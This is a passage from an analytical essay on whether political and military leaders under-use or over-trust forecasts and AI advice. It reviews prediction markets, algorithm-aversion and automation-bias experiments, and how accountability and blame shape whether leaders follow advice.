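The market's advantage over the reports is weaker than it looks because the reports expressed their forecasts in words. Readers had to guess what probabilities those words meant, and their own opinions seem to have influenced the guesses. The forecasts readers made themselves, before opening the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. The market probably did beat the reports, but it may not have beaten a good analyst who gave numerical probabilities.

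Few people used the forecasts from either the prediction market or the forecasting tournament. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 people who had produced or read American intelligence. One estimated that finished reports had only ever cited the market 10 to 20 times. None knew of any attempt to include the tournament's kind of forecast in a finished report. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, ran the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished service wasn't a research agency's job, and the funding ended in 2020.

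Fifteen of the 25 interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports, and analysts gained nothing by citing them. One interviewee thought that middle managers would fear a system that recorded their mistakes. Fourteen cited decision-makers' lack of interest, and twelve said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst had thought the prediction market was a pastime for bored colleagues. Only two interviewees complained that the tools were hard to use, and only two said they were hard to understand.

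The team took these counts mainly from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which tends to prompt talk of offices and budgets. Many interviewees also already had links to forecasting. The order of the top three reasons therefore means little, but the gap between twelve people and two is hard to dismiss. It is also surprising, given how much AI researchers worry about whether people can follow a machine's reasoning. Samotin and colleagues suggest that more interviewees might have complained about not understanding the tools' reasoning if they had used them more.

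One interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. But the difference would matter to a minister who would drop an export ban if the risk of retaliation were above 30%. The people running a forecasting service can't tell which forecasts matter unless they know the minister's threshold, and the market's designers had no regular way to ask decision-makers for theirs.

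Most people who complained of a lack of interest thought a single powerful supporter could solve the problem. They reasoned that if an under-secretary demanded the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would supply it. McNamara's career at the Pentagon suggests they were right.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an official responsible for the quality of the British government's intelligence analysis, runs Britain's version, a platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Having an official in charge probably helped it to keep going after its American counterpart had closed. Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters in February 2023, when INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform, announced that the two would compare answers to identical questions about science and technology. There is no public evidence on how many ministers read the forecasts.

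### Psychologists, judges and surgeons

Intelligence officials weren't unusual. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. A clinician could study the file, perhaps interview the person, and form a judgement, or a clerk could put a few facts into a formula with fixed weights. Meehl found about twenty studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000. The formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of them, and the clinicians in at most a sixth. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

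Most clinicians went on trusting their own judgement. Meehl himself gave the best argument for doing so. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you have just learned that he broke his leg, you should ignore the formula. However, people see such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a clinician overrides it in 20. To do better than the formula, the clinician has to catch at least 11 of its 20 mistakes, which takes great skill at spotting exceptions.

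Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime if released, but judges may overrule it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that about 90% of the judges in one court system did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider such scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released only slightly more defendants as a result, and gradually returned to their old habits within a few years.

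Some overruling is sensible, however. Judges in Virginia see risk scores at sentencing, and they often treated young offenders more leniently than the scores implied. Youth raises the predicted risk of another crime, but many people also think it reduces blame, which the scores don't measure but a judge may consider when deciding what sentence an offender deserves.

The most striking medical example comes from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a program around 1970 to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a standard form, and the program compared them with the records of earlier patients. Suppose that 25% of such patients have appendicitis, and that a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 70% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. (These figures are invented.) For a patient with the tenderness, the chance of appendicitis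 becomes:

(0.25 × 0.7) ÷ (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 54%

The program repeated this for each symptom and each likely disease. In a trial with 552 patients, its diagnosis was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the most senior doctor who saw each case. The doctors also improved while the trial lasted. The share of diseased appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again towards its old level after the trial ended in August 1972.

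This suggests that much of the benefit came from the form, which made doctors ask every patient the same careful questions, and from hearing how their diagnoses had turned out. It also means the hospital lost a benefit its own doctors had seen. A much larger trial followed in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports that the accuracy of first diagnoses rose from 46% to 65% and that deaths fell by 22%. The trial compared the periods before and after the computers arrived, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the improvement.

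The program still never became a normal part of emergency care in Britain, even though doctors in the larger trial mostly liked it. The work it required was probably a bigger obstacle than opposition from doctors. Someone had to fill in a long form for every patient, often at night, and someone else had to maintain the computer and its records after the researchers left.

### What happened to the letters

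Single cases can mislead because people retell the ones with someone to blame. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up all 73 comparable experiments that a team of behavioural scientists had run with 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a new letter or email, while some reworded one that the city already sent, such as a notice asking people to pay a traffic fine. If evidence leads straight to adoption anywhere, it should have done so here, because either kind of change was cheap, the city's own staff had helped to design it, and the lawyers had already approved it.

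DellaVigna and colleagues counted a change as adopted if the department had used any tested version again. The cities did this in 27% of cases:

| Kind of experiment | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change had no effect or made things worse | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| The change seemed to help, but chance could explain it | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| The change clearly helped | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| The city had no such letter before the experiment | 6 of 52 | 12% |
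| The city was already sending a similar letter | 14 of 21 | 67% |

There were too few experiments to rule out that clear success raises the chance of adoption by as much as 25 percentage points. But adoption was 55 points higher for existing letters than for new ones, and experts the team surveyed had expected a difference of only 11. A city that already sent a letter had someone whose job was to send it, and that person only had to change the words. Cities usually stopped sending letters that the experiment had created, and sent nothing in their place.

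In a study by DellaVigna and colleagues, cities ended up with about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every change that worked. Forgetting doesn't explain the shortfall, since 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered the results had them right. When asked what would help most, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

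Advice on war or sanctions is very different from a reworded parking notice. Leaders have more reason to care whether such advice is accurate, but much less evidence that it is.

### Which obstacles does a chatbot remove?

Conversational AI deals best with the complaint that forecasters answered questions nobody had asked. A minister can ask about a proposed ban, then about a narrower one, and then about the effect on a nervous ally. The prediction market couldn't handle such open-ended questioning, because its questions needed answers that someone could check. To turn a warning about violence into a market question, for instance, someone using Stastny and Lehner's method might define a lethal confrontation as at least 100 deaths within a week. The AI's answers are more relevant to the minister but much harder to score. An AI advisor could supplement each broad answer with a few narrow, dated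 forecasts that can be scored, but someone has to ask for them.

A chatbot also fits easily into a leader's own day, but less easily into a ministry's routine. Judging by the city letters, an AI forecast is more likely to last as a new paragraph in the sanctions paper that the minister already reads than as a separate report. But an established format carries bad advice just as effectively. The false report about the Chinese ship went so far partly because it looked like every other intelligence report. The cities also kept using letters that had failed their tests about as often as letters that had passed, so widespread use of AI advice won't be much evidence that the advice is good.

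The lack of an owner matters less to a minister with a private subscription, but a ministry still needs someone to store the forecasts, check what happened, and repeat the tests when the supplier replaces the model. Official chat tools can lose their owners too. The British government's AI incubator closed its Redbox tool, and the trade department turned to an assistant of its own, according to the web page of the Department for Business and Trade's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme*. A department that changes tools this way needs to carry over the record of past answers, or its staff will have to judge the new tool from scratch.

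Analysts will probably resist chatbots less at first than they resisted prediction markets. The markets could have shown managers how often an analyst was wrong, whereas a chatbot helps the analyst write a better report without tracking the analyst's accuracy. Analysts are likely to resist again as soon as someone proposes publishing the accuracy of their department's forecasts next to the model's.

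Political embarrassment is still a risk, and it may have grown. DARPA's team could have considered how its contract about the king of Jordan would look before putting it on a public website, but a minister typing a question to an AI late in the evening may not stop to think. "What are the chances that our ally's government falls this year?" is a reasonable question to ask before signing a defence agreement, though it would be very embarrassing if it became public. The minister can avoid that risk by asking on a private phone, but then the ministry has no record of the answer and can't check later whether it was right.

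## Do people in authority trust machine advice too little or too much?

In some experiments on machine advice, people reject a formula that forecasts better than they do, while in others they follow a computer even though they could see for themselves that it is wrong. Much of this difference depends on whether people had watched the machine make mistakes and whose judgement they would have used instead.

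The results are harder to apply to senior decision-makers, because hardly any took part. Most subjects were students or people doing paid tasks online. The subjects closest to real authority were about 100 officers at two American war colleges, 70 national security professionals, and about 300 managers and executives.

### After people see the mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with nearly 2,400 people. In the first, 361 young people at a university laboratory played admissions officers. They read the applications of former business students and predicted how each student had ranked in the class, as a percentile. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same information.

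Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Others saw the model's forecasts and results, a third group did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own next ten forecasts or the model's.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model's results alongside their own or another person's. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen nothing and 2.5 among those who had watched it forecast. Watching their own mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves by less than half as much, and that drop could be due to chance.

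People who expected a lot from a sophisticated model had reason to lose some confidence in it. Its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, and guessing 50 every time would have missed by 25 if the students' true percentiles were spread evenly. But people were wrong to fall back on their own forecasts, which missed by an average of 27.

Fifteen forecasts were also too few to show everyone that the model was better. Of the 90 people in the first study who saw both their own results and the model's, 29 had done at least as well as the model. But the other 61 also chose the model less often than people who had seen no results from it, so the small number of forecasts doesn't explain the whole effect.

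In another task, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Seeing its results still made people less willing to use it, but the effect was weaker. A model therefore seems to lose less trust when its advantage is obvious. An AI advisor on sanctions or deterrence is unlikely to have such an obvious advantage.

Suppose an AI model and an ambassador both predict that retaliation against an export ban is likely, and none comes. A foreign minister with this kind of algorithm aversion might stop using the model but keep the ambassador in the job.

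### Before people see the mistakes

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who knew nothing of a machine's record often preferred its advice to advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

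Logg and colleagues then used the same airline task and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. People chose the model's estimate over another participant's 88% of the time, and over their own 66% of the time.

Both sets of findings can be true because they describe trust at different times. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model or were roughly undecided. Trust began fairly high and fell when people saw the model's errors.

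The gap between 88% and 66% explains more of the disagreement. People were almost equally confident in the model in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. An experiment that compares a machine with someone's own opinion will therefore show more "aversion" than one that compares it with another advisor, even if people view the machine the same way in both.

The initial preference for machines is not universal either. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when they chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many came to favour the algorithm more once they learned something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

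A minister who starts to use a chatbot will usually get dozens of answers before anyone can check the important ones. The minister will therefore probably start like the people who guessed weights, with a fairly good opinion of the machine but no record of its accuracy. Logg and colleagues point out that people make many consequential decisions without ever learning how accurate the advice was. Some errors would still show up quickly. An invented treaty clause, for example, could embarrass the minister the same day, and might damage trust more than a poor forecast about 2030.

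### Professionals who discounted everyone

The most relevant experiment by Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 American national security professionals. Most of the professionals were government employees or contractors, and a colleague in government had sent them the survey through email lists. Their average age was 46, and all but three were men. They were experienced but not necessarily senior. They averaged 3.7 when asked how often they made forecasts for their jobs, on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day").

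Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts in 2016:

- Would Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars that year?
- Would the European Union, one of its members or a North American country impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of the year?
- Would Britain formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017?

For the forecasts, the advice was the average from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants heard that it came from the tournament's forecasters, and others that it came from an algorithm.

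The online workers gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The professionals gave it little weight in either case, less than the 30% or so that is usual in such experiments. The two groups were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from a person. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the online workers were more accurate because they gave it more weight than the professionals did.

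The evidence that the professionals barely changed their estimates is stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate, which rests on only three forecasts. The advice gave cyber sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on 29 December, so anyone who ignored that advice was lucky.

The professionals discounted advice from people in the same way, so this was not distrust of machines in particular. Discounting the advice might have been right if their own errors were much smaller than the advisor's. But the tournament average combined the views of many forecasters, and few individuals do much better than such an average. Explaining to these officials how an algorithm works would probably not have helped, since they presumably knew how other people work and discounted their advice too.

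### A little knowledge of AI

People's knowledge of AI also affects how readily they defer to it, though the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft and had a few seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

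Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

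These percentages include cases where the AI agreed with people and they had no reason to change their answers. The experiment made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was right about half the time and, on a question with two possible answers, would contradict a person's first answer about half the time. If people changed their answers only when the AI contradicted them, a rate of 25% means that they gave way in half of the disagreements, and a rate of 16% means that they gave way in about a third.

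People with a moderate background deferred half the time to an advisor that was no more accurate than a coin flip. They couldn't have known this, because they heard only that the advisor had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and never learned whether its recommendations were right.

The curve is a reason to worry about half-informed users, but it isn't strong evidence. Changing an answer was sometimes right, so the rate shows how often people deferred, not how often they were wrong to. The fall at the top also depends on only 25 of the 9,000 people, those who answered both quiz questions correctly.

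This is a guess, but a prime minister who has used a chatbot for six months, with good results and no instruction in how it fails, might well be near the top of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn thought it reasonable to study the public partly because fairly junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House", identify aircraft. That makes sense for the task, but it makes the results less informative about those elites.

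Two other findings may apply better to senior decision-makers. People changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well in practice. A foreign minister who has dealt with a rival government for ten years will probably resist a model's advice about that government, but may accept almost any advice about the market for machine tools.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

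For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft exercise in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
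|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but both groups seem to have rejected right advice equally often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not also reduce algorithm aversion. The claim about automation bias holds up fairly well, but the claim about algorithm aversion depends on which total the percentages were calculated from.

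The counts are too large to cover only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, which is how Kahn and colleagues describe them. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included AI advice of any kind. The table lists 516, but the AI would have contradicted the cadet in only about half of the trials with advice.

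So 3.9% is the share of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right. The last row of the table corrects for this, using a separate analysis of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. In that analysis, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and members of the public more than one time in six.

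The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem. The trial totals suggest that they count cases as algorithm aversion even when a cadet correctly called an aircraft friendly and the AI agreed. In those cases, the cadet had no different advice to switch to.

By a rough calculation, the cadets left uncorrected about half of the mistakes that the AI could have fixed, and the public left about 80%. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have come with correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of those were already right and 59 were wrong. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the 258 trials, so they left about 30 of the 59 mistakes uncorrected. The same steps for the public give about 304 uncorrected mistakes out of 382.

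On these assumptions, the cadets were much better than the public at taking correct advice when they needed it, although the published rates are almost identical. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the cadets' first answers were probably worse in the test. If only 65% of those answers were right, the cadets would have left about two-thirds of their mistakes uncorrected. They would still have done better than the public, but by a much smaller margin.

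Even when people really do refuse to switch, they may not distrust the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A cadet who has clearly seen the wing tips doesn't need anyone else's opinion. The public, by contrast, scored 52% in practice, about what they would get by tossing a coin.

Skill probably doesn't fully explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, because the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training in AI and in military decisions may have helped, but the comparison can't establish this because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets came from one country and took part in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, whereas the public sample was drawn from nine countries in 2022. The cadets were also volunteers from a course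 that gave them a tiny amount of extra credit for answering.

The most encouraging result is that the cadets paid attention to how thoroughly the advisor had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the advisor was a machine or a person made little difference to them. The public changed its answers almost equally often for tested and untested advisors.

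The cadets were sensible to give more weight to the advisor labelled "tested", and doing so is close to calibrated trust. But in this experiment, that advisor was right no more often than the other one. A defence ministry that buys software based on a supplier's description could be misled in the same way.

### What officers at the war colleges trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to planning a war than cadets in their early twenties. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American armed forces choose their generals and admirals from this group. Nearly 100 officers supplied more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's earlier account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. They were a convenience sample, which does not represent the armed forces as a whole.

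The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several versions of something that differ in many features at once. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, in how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved, and in four other features. Because the features vary independently, a researcher can estimate the separate effect of each one by comparing average trust with and without it.

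The officers answered on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
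| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected trust nearly three times as much as precision did. Going from almost no deaths to the highest number lowered trust by about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did knowing that China or Russia had adopted it too.

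Officers' average trust ratings were mostly above the midpoint, although Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI. Some were sceptical, and one expressed algorithm aversion as a matter of principle, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". But on average, officers rated fully autonomous systems at 0.59 and the most precise ones at 0.70. Only systems that killed the most civilians fell below the midpoint, at 0.47.

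The larger difficulty is that the officers surveyed only read about US Army forces adopting "a new AI-enabled military technology" and received no advice themselves. Lushenko interprets their answers as trust in AI for strategic decisions, and argues that the same considerations apply at every level of war. The earlier account for the Modern War Institute presented the survey as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield, which fits the survey's wording better.

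The descriptions also included the results, and knowing that a system killed hundreds of civilians can make it easy to decide not to trust it. A commander who asks an AI advisor whether a deployment will provoke an attack has to decide before anyone knows the answer. The survey is therefore good evidence of what these officers care about, but it doesn't measure how much advice would influence them. It was conducted in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before American forces used AI to speed up their targeting in the war against Iran.

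In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets from officer training programmes at American universities answered the same kind of survey. According to the Modern War Institute, they trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept imprecise ones, particularly if those contributed most to the mission. This difference is a reason not to assume that generals behave like cadets. It doesn't contradict the West Point results, because the two studies measured different things.

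### Executives and civil servants

A 2025 experiment with business leaders came closer to how a leader might use a chatbot. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, who described it in *Harvard Business Review*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the chip maker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with one another, while the rest consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could revise their forecast afterwards.

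The executives who used ChatGPT made worse forecasts than those who talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, while discussion made the others more cautious.

The growth in confidence is more worrying than the poor forecasts. Nobody can predict a share price a month ahead with much accuracy, so almost any increase in certainty was unjustified. Part of the difference came from the benefit of talking to colleagues, so the comparison does not show that ChatGPT was worse than no advisor. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. A better model might give a more accurate forecast, or might more readily respond that it couldn't give one.

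Unlike these executives, the national security professionals hardly changed their estimates. One possible reason is that the professionals saw only a number with a label, while ChatGPT could give the executives reasons, recent history and answers to follow-up questions, which make a forecast feel better founded. Another is that few of the executives were experts on Nvidia, whereas the professionals worked on security for a living.

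Officials have also taken part in experiments, though on administrative rather than strategic questions. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Neither members of the public nor civil servants followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's when other information suggested the prediction was wrong.

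In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious. It is unclear how long such caution lasts.

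The tendency to follow convenient advice is probably the more important finding for senior leaders. A minister who already wants an export ban may accept a forecast of no retaliation at once but send a forecast of retaliation back for further work. The average weight this minister gives AI advice over a year might be 0.5, which would look balanced even though the advice had never stopped the minister from doing anything.

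No published experiment seems to have measured how much AI advice influences serving ministers, legislators or ambassadors in their own decisions. Such people are hard to recruit, and few would agree to have their judgement scored.

### From aircraft to export bans

Senior leaders are probably also reluctant to take advice, at least on subjects they know well. This reluctance appeared among professionals of roughly their age and occupation, and it fits the wider finding that people give their own opinions too much weight. People also tend to reach high office by holding firm views and defending them.

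But a minister may sign twenty papers in a morning on matters that other people have studied, with no first opinion on most of them. The experiments on weight of advice don't cover this situation, because participants in those experiments always give a first estimate. When a leader has no opinion to defend, the danger is more likely to be that nobody questions the advice at all.

Automation bias will also look different in a minister's decisions. In the aircraft exercise, the evidence against the AI was on the screen. A minister's evidence might be an embassy report that could itself be mistaken, so trusting the model over the report isn't always an error. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft, whereas a minister may have weeks to consider sanctions and a staff to check the forecast, although much of that advantage disappears in a crisis.

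Kahn and colleagues could measure only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. They could not measure the other kind, failing to act when a machine raises no alarm, which may be more dangerous in strategic advice. A minister who asks a model for the main risks of a ban and gets five may never think about a sixth, and no experiment with two possible answers can detect such an omission.

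Too little trust can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

Senior leaders will probably trust AI advice too little on questions where they consider themselves experts, and too much on unfamiliar questions or whenever it supports what they already want to do. The evidence that experts under-use advice is moderately good. The evidence that leaders over-use it is weaker, because it comes mainly from research on the public, on executives guessing a share price, and on convenient advice in general. If both patterns hold, a campaign to make leaders trust AI more, or less, would correct one error and make the other worse.

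The finding that people quickly lose trust after a mistake is the hardest to apply. The people who judged business students saw 15 results within minutes, but a foreign minister might see the outcome of only three important forecasts in a term. If a good advisor is right 80% of the time, it has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting all three of its first forecasts right. About half of the ministers who use it will therefore see at least one mistake.

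An advisor that is right only 60% of the time will still get its first three forecasts right for about 22% of ministers. Some ministers will therefore come to depend on a mediocre advisor after three lucky forecasts, and others will abandon a good one after one early mistake.

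## How does accountability change a leader's use of AI advice?

An advisor's good record is reason enough to follow its advice if a minister only wants to be right, but a minister who also wants to keep the job has to consider how the decision will look if it fails. Critics may care more about who suggested the decision than about whether it was sensible.

Suppose an AI model advises the foreign minister to drop the ban on machine tool exports. The minister can follow or reject the advice, and the result can be good or bad. How much blame the minister is likely to get depends on whether ministers normally consult AI.

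| The minister | Result | While consulting AI is unusual | Once consulting AI is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | Good | Little attention | Little attention |
| Follows the advice | Bad | Heavy blame for trusting a chatbot | Light blame, since others would have done the same |
| Rejects the advice | Good | Little attention | Some credit for independent judgement |
| Rejects the advice | Bad | Light blame for an ordinary mistake | Heavy blame for ignoring a warning |

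Bad results matter most, because voters and newspapers tend to punish failure more than they reward success. John Maynard Keynes noticed the same thing among investors in 1936, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

Some invented numbers show how this can distort a decision. Say that the advice is good, so that following it fails 20% of the time and rejecting it fails 30% of the time. While consulting AI is unusual, a failure costs the minister 10 units of blame for following the chatbot and 5 for ignoring it. The expected blame is:

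- following: 0.2 × 10 = 2
- rejecting: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

With these penalties, the minister is safer rejecting even good advice unless it cuts the risk of failure by more than half.

Once consulting AI is normal, the penalties swap. The expected penalty is now 0.2 × 5 = 1 for following the advice and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for rejecting it, so the minister follows it. This works when the advice is good, but the minister would also follow bad advice that raised the risk of failure from 20% to 35%, because the expected penalty for following it (0.35 × 5 = 1.75) is still lower than for rejecting it (0.2 × 10 = 2).

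The minister could also follow the advice and hide where it came from. While using AI is unusual, the minister would then lose only 5 units after a failure if nobody finds out, and perhaps 15 if somebody does. With a 10% chance of exposure, the average loss is 6 units per failure, or 1.2 once the chance of failure is included, which is lower than for either open choice. The country also gets the better policy, but nobody can check the advice or learn from it.

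Once it is normal for ministers to use AI, they no longer have a reason to hide advice they followed, but they now have a reason to hide advice they rejected. For example, a minister could rephrase a question until the model gives an answer that supports their view, then file only that answer.

### Do officials and jurors behave this way?

Officials seem to protect themselves at their organisations' expense. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration and reported in 2019 that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive, meaning that the manager passed over the option they thought best for the organisation and chose one that was easier to justify if things went wrong. Managers probably under-report such decisions. The survey wasn't about AI, though, so it doesn't show whether managers would find it easier to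 justify following AI advice or rejecting it.

In a 2021 study of medical liability, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after getting a treatment recommendation from an AI system. When the system had recommended standard care, people were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, people were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice.

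That is hard to reconcile with the third column of the table. If people were eager to punish anyone who trusted AI, we would expect them to judge a doctor more favorably for rejecting its unusual advice and providing conventional care.

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in which people acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share rose to 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. It fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, though that 6-point drop may be chance. Jurors were less harsh on the radiologist when they also heard how often the AI raised false alarms.

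A written warning from an AI advisor is therefore a liability for a minister as soon as it arrives. The finding about false alarms suggests that a minister could justify ignoring the warning by showing that half of the model's warnings are false.

But people may not blame public officials the way jurors blame doctors. In 2024, Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy published survey experiments from the United States about judges who received advice from an algorithm. People didn't blame a judge significantly more or less for agreeing or disagreeing with the algorithm, and the algorithm mattered no more than other sources of advice.

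These experiments leave out opposition parties and journalists, who do most of the blaming in politics. Survey participants read a neutral paragraph and give a rating. Opposition parties want the minister's job and journalists want a story, and both can make a small matter politically damaging. The argument that leaders face heavy blame for using AI while it is unusual therefore rests mostly on what has happened to real politicians.

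### Who absorbs the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, most of the blame falls on the nearest person, and little of it falls on the technology or its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots had a few minutes to understand the problem, and they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because automation normally did most of the flying there. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion didn't look beyond them.

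A targeting officer who has to approve hundreds of recommendations in a day is in a similar position. A president has more control, and can decide whether to consult the AI and how long to think about its answer. Elish's account therefore explains the caution of staff better than that of leaders. If a general orders the headquarters to use a planning tool and the plan fails, the general can say that the staff should have checked it. If the staff expect this, they have a reason to delay using the tool, however accurate it is.

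Erskine and Miller fear that political and military leaders will use AI to escape responsibility for decisions about war. If people come to see a language model as able to bear responsibility, that would let leaders "off the moral hook" and tempt them to hand those decisions to the model.

This worry assumes that leaders will feel less responsible and that the public will blame them less. The first prediction is plausible, but no one has tested it on people who have ordered a war. The experiments with judges are weak evidence against the second. Even a leader with no illusions about AI could try blaming it if they thought voters might accept the excuse.

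Leaders have long used human advisors as cover, sometimes to good effect. In 1988 Congress had an independent commission choose which American military bases to close, and agreed to accept or reject the list as a whole. Many members thought the country had too many bases, but none wanted to vote to close the one at home. The commission let them close bases and avoid much of the blame. However, the commissioners were named people with reputations, and Congress could question them. If a leader blames a chatbot, nobody can hold it accountable in the same way, and it can't resign.

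### The demand for Trump's prompts

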